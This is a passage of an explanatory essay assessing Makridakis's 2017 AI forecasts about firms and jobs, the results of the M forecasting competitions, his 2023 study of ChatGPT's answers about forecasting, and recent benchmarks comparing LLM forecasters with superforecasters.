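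Most of the digital firms he cited have kept their lead. Apple, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were worth about six times as much in March 2026 as in his December 2016 figures, according to PwC's *Global Top 100 companies* (2026). Berkshire Hathaway was worth about two and a half times as much. In 2018 Makridakis expected blockchain, a shared digital record that no single company controls, to weaken intermediaries such as Amazon, but Amazon was the world's fifth most valuable company in March 2026.

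Today's AI developers fit his argument better in one respect, because competitors can copy their methods. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free model that was about as good at reasoning as one OpenAI had introduced a few months earlier. But competitors can't copy the enormous numbers of chips they need to train and run the best models.

Makridakis's argument leaves out the companies that supply AI and the hardware it runs on. If every firm needs AI to compete, whoever controls a scarce part of the supply can charge a lot for it. According to PwC, in the year to March 2026 the market value of the chip designer Nvidia rose by 60%, that of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC doubled, and that of the memory-chip maker SK Hynix more than quadrupled. Makers of application software lost about a quarter of their value over the same period. Investors seem to have favoured the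 owners of scarce equipment over companies whose products AI might make easier to copy.

But a shortage may not last, and investors have begun to doubt whether the spending will pay off. The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world's most valuable company* (2026) reports that Apple passed Nvidia on 30 October, with a value of $5.03 trillion against $4.93 trillion. Alphabet and Amazon had spent so heavily on AI that their free cash flow, the cash left after investment, had turned negative, while Apple had largely avoided such spending. The big spenders may be in the position Makridakis described, where each has to invest because the others do. Apple's success doesn't refute him, since a firm can use AI without building its own data centres.

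Thoelcke (2026), in *Nvidia Lost the World's Most Valuable Company Title*, notes that Cisco never regained the top position after losing it, while Apple and Microsoft have each done so. Cisco is the closest precedent for Nvidia because it sold networking equipment during the Internet boom, but it is only one case.

He also wrote that breakthrough ideas "do not require expensive laboratories or huge financing", and that start-ups around the world would spread wealth more evenly among countries that encouraged innovation. But developing AI, at least the most advanced kind, now takes a great deal of money. By PwC's figures, the American share of the value of the world's 100 largest companies rose from 61% in 2016 to 75% in 2026. That doesn't rule out successful start-ups elsewhere, but it is the opposite of the trend he expected.

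### Can a computer make a breakthrough?

Makridakis based his claim that computers would not innovate on a 2015 HuffPost article by Nick Jankel, who runs innovation projects. Jankel argued that algorithms follow rules, while people who make breakthroughs break them. He added that any breakthrough from an algorithm would only rearrange what people already knew, and concluded that no computer would ever come up with anything like hip hop or Instagram.

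Makridakis thought Jankel was "probably right". Yet he had listed the same argument among the doubters' views, just after rejecting Dreyfus's similar claim that formal rules could not capture human expertise. He never explained why he found the argument more convincing for creativity than for expertise.

Jankel uses "rules" to mean both the instructions a program follows and the conventions an artist breaks. A program can follow all its instructions and still break a convention, as AlphaGo did in 2016 when it played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators at first took for a mistake. In 2018, Makridakis himself wrote that chess and Go programs sometimes made highly creative moves.

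Mathematics is a stronger counterexample. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms by fixed rules, but finding the right derivation can take centuries, so rearranging what people already know can produce something new. Todd reported that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. That solution shows that computers can make breakthroughs, at least in mathematics.

Success in business is harder to check than a proof, which a program can test against a clear standard. Nobody could have confirmed that Instagram was a good idea without launching it. AI also still does worse at open-ended research, where researchers have to decide which question is worth asking. Tadepalli's point that AI may struggle with less clearly defined tasks applies here too. Jankel was more convincing when he observed that innovators also have to win people over, which takes empathy and influence.

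Makridakis could have made his argument about competition without Jankel. If every firm could buy a computer that produced breakthroughs, creativity would also become a competitive requirement, and firms would differ mainly in their data, equipment, money and reputation. This would hurt the talented employees he expected to decide which firms succeeded.

### What would happen to jobs?

Makridakis mostly reported other people's figures on employment. He cited an estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that AI could displace 47% of all occupations. He also used McKinsey's high figures for routine work. For other work, McKinsey estimated that machines could take over 25% of unpredictable physical work, 20% of interactions with stakeholders, 18% of work that applies expertise and 9% of managing others.

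These figures concern what machines could do, and employers may take decades to put those abilities to use. The 18% figure for expertise already looks too low, given what AI has achieved in mathematics. Makridakis's own list of threatened jobs has held up better. It included financial advisers, medical specialists and people who do advanced computer work, as well as the 3.5 million unionised truck drivers he counted in the United States.

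He presented two views on whether new jobs would replace the old ones. The economist Milton Friedman held that human wants are infinite, so entrepreneurs will always find new work for people as long as customers can pay for it. Others asked what would happen if machines could do the new jobs too. Makridakis predicted that jobs such as personal trainer, coach, diet consultant and private teacher would make up for those lost, but he did not estimate how many there would be. He expected people with higher incomes to pay for these services, so his solution to unemployment partly depends on inequality.

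He also reported that jobs requiring social skills had grown by 10% a year between 1980 and 2012. That can't be right, because growth at that rate for 32 years would have multiplied them by 21:

1.10³² ≈ 21

He probably mistook a change in their share of all jobs over the whole period for annual growth.

On inequality, Makridakis described critics' fear that automation would destroy middle-income jobs while adding jobs at the top and bottom. He wrote that governments must respond with a guaranteed minimum income, higher taxes on the very rich or higher inheritance taxes. In his conclusions, though, he called both higher unemployment and greater inequality "debatable".

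He was more definite about developing countries. Once robots could replace cheap labour, he argued, firms would have no reason to manufacture abroad and would bring production home. Poorer countries would also struggle to pay for AI of their own. He advised them to educate young people in AI so that they could attract foreign investment.

He was hopeful about working hours and saw no reason why the standard week could not halve again, to about 20 hours. It had already fallen by more than half since the beginning of the industrial revolution, when people worked fifteen hours a day, six or seven days a week. He wrote that optimists hoped everyone could live like the citizens of ancient Athens, with robots in place of slaves.

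### The forecasts in late 2026

Makridakis's forecasts run to 2037, so some of them have more than ten years left.

| Forecast or possibility in the 2017 article | Evidence by late 2026 | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Successful firms will resemble digital firms more than traditional ones | In March the five most valuable were Nvidia, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon | Correct so far |
| Firms will appoint chief AI officers | The job title is now common | Happened |
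| Wealth will spread more evenly among innovative countries | The American share of the top 100 companies' value has risen | Has not happened |
| AI will bring immense productivity gains | No large effect on total output yet | Has not happened yet |
| Critics fear the full effect on jobs within a decade | No large effect on total employment yet | Very unlikely by 2027 |
| Factory work will return from developing countries | Tariffs make AI's effect hard to isolate | Unclear |
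| The working week could halve | Forty hours is still the American standard | Has not happened, but he set no date |
| New service jobs will make up for those lost | Total employment has not yet fallen sharply | Too early to judge |
| Nobody will automate the four success factors before 2037 | AI makes breakthroughs in mathematics, but people still run large firms | Too early to judge |

The evidence on output and employment comes from Todd's review of recent forecasts. If neither has changed much because of AI, output per worker can't have changed much either. But steady totals can hide job losses in particular occupations, especially if firms hire fewer beginners instead of dismissing experienced staff. The delay also fits Makridakis's comparison with electricity, which was slow to raise productivity. Almost any delay would fit that comparison, so his 2037 deadline is important for judging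 whether he was right.

The forecast of shorter working hours may not come true even with more time. The United States adopted the 40-hour standard in 1940, and the digital revolution did not shorten it. Higher productivity allows people to work less, but they can choose to earn more instead, and employers may not offer them the choice.

Makridakis developed his predictions further in a series for *Foresight*, a journal for working forecasters, which ran from autumn 2017 to autumn 2018 and grew from four parts to five. *Forecasting the Impact of Artificial Intelligence, Part 3 of 4* (Makridakis, 2018) covers firms and employment and again compares the effects on developed and developing countries. The journal's editors collected the series in Foresight's *Artificial Intelligence Guidebook* (2019). They wrote that he predicted worsening inequality in work and wealth, which is firmer than the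 word he used in 2017, "debatable". In the same collection, the economist Ira Sohn was gloomier and titled a chapter "Step Aside, Climate Change—Get Ready for Mass Unemployment".

Other forecasters thought the predictions needed more support. Davies (2019), in *Commentary on Spyros Makridakis's article "Forecasting the Impact of Artificial Intelligence"*, supplemented the employment predictions with forecasts from a panel of experts. Vanston (2019), in *Forecasting the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, praised the series but considered its forecasts of AI performance weak. This is a serious problem for the employment forecasts, because when AI threatens a job depends on when it can do the work well and cheaply. Makridakis named many jobs at risk, from truck driver to medical specialist, but did not say in what order or in which years machines could take them over.

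## What do his competitions and his study of ChatGPT show about AI?

Makridakis tested AI himself on one task, forecasting. In 2018 he found that neural networks forecast worse than exponential smoothing, a technique from the 1940s. Machine learning has since caught up, and in some tests it has done better.

### How an M-competition works

The organisers collect many time series, or measurements of one quantity over time, such as monthly sales. They withhold the end of each series, and entrants forecast it from the rest. The organisers rank the entrants by their average error. Fitting the past closely, as the curve through 28 months of copper prices did, does not improve a method's rank unless the method also predicts the withheld values.

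One common measure of error is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE. For k forecasts, it is:

sMAPE = (2 ÷ k) × sum of [ |actual − forecast| ÷ (|actual| + |forecast|) ] × 100%

Suppose a shop sold 100, 120 and 150 units in three successive months, against forecasts of 110, 120 and 130. The three terms are 10 ÷ 210 = 0.048, 0, and 20 ÷ 280 = 0.071. They add up to 0.119, and multiplying by 2/3 gives an sMAPE of 7.9%.

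Because sMAPE is a percentage, the organisers can average it over series measured in dollars and series measured in tonnes. But if the true value is 100, sMAPE gives a forecast of 90 a larger error than a forecast of 110. Researchers therefore often add a second measure, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). For monthly data, MASE divides a method's average error by the average error from repeating the value from a year earlier, calculated over the known part of the series. Lower scores are better on both measures.

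| Competition | Results | Series | What did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1982 | 1,001 | Simple methods did about as well as complex ones |
| M3 | 2000 | 3,003 | Theta, a simple statistical method |
| M4 | 2018 | 100,000 | A hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network |
| M5 | 2020 | about 42,000 | Machine-learning methods |

A statistical method has a simple form that its designer fixes in advance. Basic exponential smoothing, for example, has one main number to choose, α, which lies between 0 and 1:

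new estimate = α × latest value + (1 − α) × previous estimate

A machine-learning method, such as a neural network, learns the form of the pattern from the data, so in principle it can find patterns that smoothing misses.

### Simple methods beat neural networks

In 2017 Makridakis and two colleagues read a journal article that reported remarkably accurate forecasts of share prices, which are close to random walks. They asked its authors for the details needed to repeat the work, got no reply, and then ran their own comparison.

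In *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (2018), Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos tested eight statistical methods and ten machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series from M3, withholding the last 18 months of each series. The table gives the sMAPE of some of these methods.

| Method | Type | One month ahead | Average over 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETS (automatic exponential smoothing) | statistical | 7.12% | 11.26% |
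| ARIMA (uses recent values and recent errors) | statistical | 7.19% | 11.28% |
| Theta | statistical | 7.23% | 10.89% |
| Bayesian neural network | machine learning | 8.17% | 12.09% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (a basic neural network) | machine learning | 8.39% | 12.29% |
| Naive 2 (latest value, adjusted for season) | statistical | 8.58% | 12.77% |
| LSTM (a network with a memory) | machine learning | 11.67% | not tested |

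One month ahead, seven of the eight statistical methods beat all ten machine-learning methods. The eighth, Naive 2, beat eight of the ten.

Makridakis and colleagues wrote that the statistical methods dominated on both measures and at every horizon, which slightly overstates the result. Over 18 months, the Bayesian network had a MASE of 0.93, better than three of the statistical methods and not far behind ARIMA's 0.89. The perceptron had an advantage no real forecaster has, because the researchers chose the data preparation that gave it the lowest MASE on the withheld months. A different preparation would have cut its sMAPE to 7.96%, still worse than seven of the statistical methods.

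The three machine-learning methods that fitted the known months most closely were among the worst at forecasting, probably because they had learned noise as if it were a pattern. The perceptron took about 83 times as long to run as the naive method, while Theta took about six times as long.

### Why learning from many series mattered

In *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting* (2019), Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares objected that the M3 series were too short, averaging 118 observations. They took 90 series of 1,000 observations each and made every method forecast the next value from the first 18 observations, then from the first 19, and so on. The statistical methods did better at first, but the machine-learning methods overtook them as the number of observations grew. Makridakis and his colleagues had warned that longer series might change their result.

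The objection is sound, but most firms can't act on it, since 1,000 monthly observations take 83 years to collect. Training one model on many series is more practical.

The perceptron shows why this helps. At its largest, it had five inputs and 11 hidden units. Each hidden unit has six numbers to learn and the output has 12, which makes:

11 × 6 + 12 = 78

In 2018 the researchers trained a separate network on each series, so each network had to learn up to 78 numbers from roughly a hundred observations. Pooling the 1,045 series would have provided about 100,000 observations. A pooled model can also learn from one product how another is likely to behave. If a shop has sold an ice cream for only one summer, the model can use the sales of other ice creams to tell a seasonal peak from a lasting rise.

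M4 showed the value of this approach two months after the 2018 study appeared. Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, won with a method that combined exponential smoothing, which modeled the level and seasonal pattern of each series, with a neural network that learned from many series at once. By sMAPE, it was almost 10% more accurate than the competition's benchmark, an average of three kinds of exponential smoothing. The best method in M3 had beaten the same benchmark by 4%. M4's runner-up used machine learning to weight several forecasts, most of them statistical. The six pure machine learning entries still did badly, and none beat the benchmark.

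In M5, which used Walmart's daily sales, the leading entries were pure machine learning and beat every statistical benchmark. Many used LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The series were closely related, covering the same products in different shops and the totals for larger areas. Walmart also supplied prices and promotions, which simple smoothing cannot use, so pooling the series was only part of the reason for the change.

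Pooling also needs a flexible model. In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) fitted linear regressions across many M3 series at once. The regressions had an overall sMAPE of 16.99%, worse than Naive 2's 15.46%. A likely reason is that one linear rule cannot suit very different series, whereas a large network can learn to treat them differently.

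In *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) called the division between statistical and machine-learning methods tribal. Smyl's method supports their criticism because it belongs to both groups. Whether a method learns from one series or thousands predicts its performance better than whether it is labeled statistical or machine learning.

### The authors run the test again

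In their 2022 paper, Makridakis and his colleagues answered critics who thought they had not given deep learning a fair chance by saying that no mature deep-learning software for forecasting was publicly available when they did the original study in early 2017. That is a reasonable excuse for leaving out the newest networks, but a weaker one for training each network on a single series, since Smyl succeeded with pooling soon afterwards.

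Their better answer was to repeat the comparison with pooled networks, training 50 networks of each of four types and taking the median of all 200 forecasts. On the same 1,045 series, the pooled networks had an sMAPE of 10.41%, against 10.97% for a combination of ARIMA and ETS. On all 3,003 M3 series, the figures were 12.27% and 13.04%.

Much of this success came from combining the networks. On the 1,045 series, none of the four types alone beat ETS by sMAPE. The combination of networks was 8% less accurate than the statistical combination for the first month, but 8% more accurate for the eighteenth. Makridakis and colleagues suspected that this was because the statistical methods are tuned to minimise the error one step ahead, while the networks are trained to predict all 18 months together. To check, they tuned one smoothing method both ways. Tuning it for 18 months improved its long-range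 forecasts but worsened its short-range ones.

The gain required far more computing time. Training the 200 networks and producing the forecasts took 20,680 minutes, or more than 14 days, compared with 78 minutes for the statistical combination. Finding good settings for the networks took another 7,289 hours. A firm forecasting next month's sales would have got a less accurate forecast from the networks than from the statistical combination.

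### Models that need no training on the task

The winning M5 methods still needed training for each task, as *The Complexity Router* (2026) points out. Developers now also train large general-purpose networks on huge collections of time series, and users can apply these to their own series without further training. Even models built for text can do this to some extent. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues wrote series as strings of digits and found that GPT-3 could continue them about as well as some models designed for forecasting.

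In August 2026, Google released TimesFM-3, a model with 330 million parameters trained on more than a trillion observations. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) tested it on 1,000 monthly series from M4, using a score that combines sMAPE and MASE and equals 1 for a naive forecast. TimesFM-3 scored 0.862, better than automatic ARIMA (0.891) but worse than Smyl's 2018 method (0.848) and the M4 runner-up (0.831).

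Even that result may overstate TimesFM-3's accuracy, because the M4 data have been public for years and the model may have trained on them. Ebrahim and colleagues therefore also used 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the model's documented training data end. ARIMA had a lower average MASE (0.540) than TimesFM-3 (0.607), but the difference was not statistically significant. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) is more favourable to AI models. It reports that leading general-purpose models often beat tuned statistical methods on GIFT-Eval, a large public benchmark, but also warns that overlap with the training data can inflate such scores.

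Two weaknesses that Makridakis found in machine learning in 2018, poor accuracy on short series and long computing times, have largely gone. When the researchers gave each method only the last 24 months of the M4 series, TimesFM-3 had a lower error (a MASE of 1.046) than the best classical method (1.096), although they did not test whether the difference was significant. TimesFM-3 also took 47 milliseconds per series on an ordinary processor, compared with 2,370 for automatic ARIMA. The TimesFM-3 figure excludes the original training, which Google paid for.

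### Is a good forecaster intelligent?

These results are little evidence of how intelligent a program is. Exponential smoothing beat neural networks in 2018, but it can only smooth numbers. TimesFM-3 may have learned more than ARIMA even though the two tied. Much of what happens to sales or prices is chance, which no method can predict, so two methods that both find the pattern in a series will have similar errors, even if one can do much more on other tasks.

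In 2018 Makridakis and his colleagues argued that AI had mastered Go but not forecasting because the rules of Go are known and never change, and a prediction about the game does not alter it. In business and investment, the rules can change and a forecast can influence what happens. So AI's success at Go was poor evidence that it would forecast well, and by the same reasoning its failure on M3 was poor evidence that it would do badly at other things.

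Forecasting scores show whether a program has learned something that carries over to new data. A general-purpose model that can forecast a series it was not trained on has a more general skill than a network trained on that series alone, but the skill is still limited to numbers. The competitions have also covered only part of forecasting. The review *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting* notes that they have mostly concerned single series and given few clear results on extreme outcomes.

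### Makridakis questions ChatGPT

Large language models (LLMs) learn from huge amounts of text to produce and respond to text, and can draw on much more than numbers. In *Large Language Models*, Makridakis, Petropoulos and Kang (2023) tested what ChatGPT knew about forecasting. They began with the M-competitions because they knew the right answers, as Makridakis had organised the competitions and Petropoulos had helped.

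They compared the standard ChatGPT with a version they called CustomGPT, which drew on 89 papers about the competitions. Their program cut the papers into passages of 3,000 characters, found the passages most similar to each question and gave them to ChatGPT with the question. They described CustomGPT as trained on the papers, but they did not retrain the model, so the study in effect compared ChatGPT's answers with and without passages from the papers.

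ChatGPT did badly without the papers. It named M4 as the competition with the most participants, at more than 1,000, but M4 had 49 entries and M5 had 5,507 teams. It listed two non-participants as M5 winners. It also described M6, a contest on 100 financial assets that began in 2022, as an annual event held since 2010. CustomGPT answered most of the questions correctly but listed two error measures that the M5 accuracy contest had not used.

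The second part covered when managers should use their judgment to adjust a statistical forecast, and this time CustomGPT had 166 papers to draw on. In one question, the sales manager wanted to raise a forecast by 7.5%, the production manager wanted to lower it by 5.5%, and the finance manager wanted no change. Both versions recommended that the managers discuss the forecast and reach a consensus. In other answers, CustomGPT was more specific and advised adjusting forecasts only for special events. The researchers suggested a C for ChatGPT and a B− for CustomGPT, with lower marks on specific scenarios.

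They wrote that ChatGPT "does not generate new knowledge". As a view of LLMs, this is now out of date because of AI's results in mathematics. Drawing on an article in *Forbes*, they expected future models to learn on their own, support their answers with references, and use only the relevant part of a large network for each question. The last two are now common. They also hoped for a "ForecastGPT" trained on the entire forecasting literature. They argued that earlier technologies had increased employment and that LLMs would "not be an exception", though Makridakis had been less sure in 2017.

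The journal published the paper's anonymous peer reviews. Both reviewers liked it, and one thought it might be the first article on ChatGPT and forecasting. But one asked for tables summarising the results, wondered why the authors had not tested Google's Bard, and found the literature review thin and somewhat biased. The other wanted the authors to quantify accuracy so others could repeat the work. The published version mentions the possible bias, but has no table of scores and no results for Bard. Without a scoring scheme, the C and the B− are only the authors' impressions. The clearest finding is that relevant documents made the answers more accurate.

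### Can LLMs predict events?

Makridakis and his co-authors asked ChatGPT about forecasting but did not ask it to predict anything, so their study does not show whether it can forecast. Other researchers have since asked LLMs to predict elections, wars and interest rates. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) observes that such questions often have no time series to extend. Predicting whether a candidate will become president, for example, requires weighing many kinds of evidence.

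Researchers often score these forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best LLM averaged 0.101 and superforecasters 0.081. The institute expected LLMs to match superforecasters in late 2026.

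They seem to have done so slightly early. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, makes forecasts with several models and uses another LLM to produce the final answer. Giving an LLM relevant documents and combining forecasts had both already worked for Makridakis.

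Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim of parity. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest, but some of its objections are good. The human forecasts dated from 2024, and the superforecasters had worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating they normally rely on. An earlier LLM's forecasts also had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown, so a high score may partly reflect the traders' judgment.

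The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running new contests between bots and professional forecasters. The professionals' large lead in these contests, which Good Judgment cited in July as evidence for its view, has since almost vanished. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last difference is far from statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot.

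I find the Metaculus results more convincing than those from ForecastBench, but based on both, the best AI systems likely now forecast ordinary short-term questions about as well as skilled people. De Neufville (2026) reached a similar view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* after doubting it a year earlier, though he now works with an AI forecasting company.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, names conditional forecasts as one of the remaining challenges, such as forecasting how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. In 2023, Makridakis and his co-authors gave ChatGPT a similar problem, asking how a firm should adjust its sales forecast if a competitor cut its price by 7.5%. Both versions of ChatGPT gave general advice about studying past sales and the market, and neither gave a number. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because a firm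 sees what happens only under the conditions that occur.
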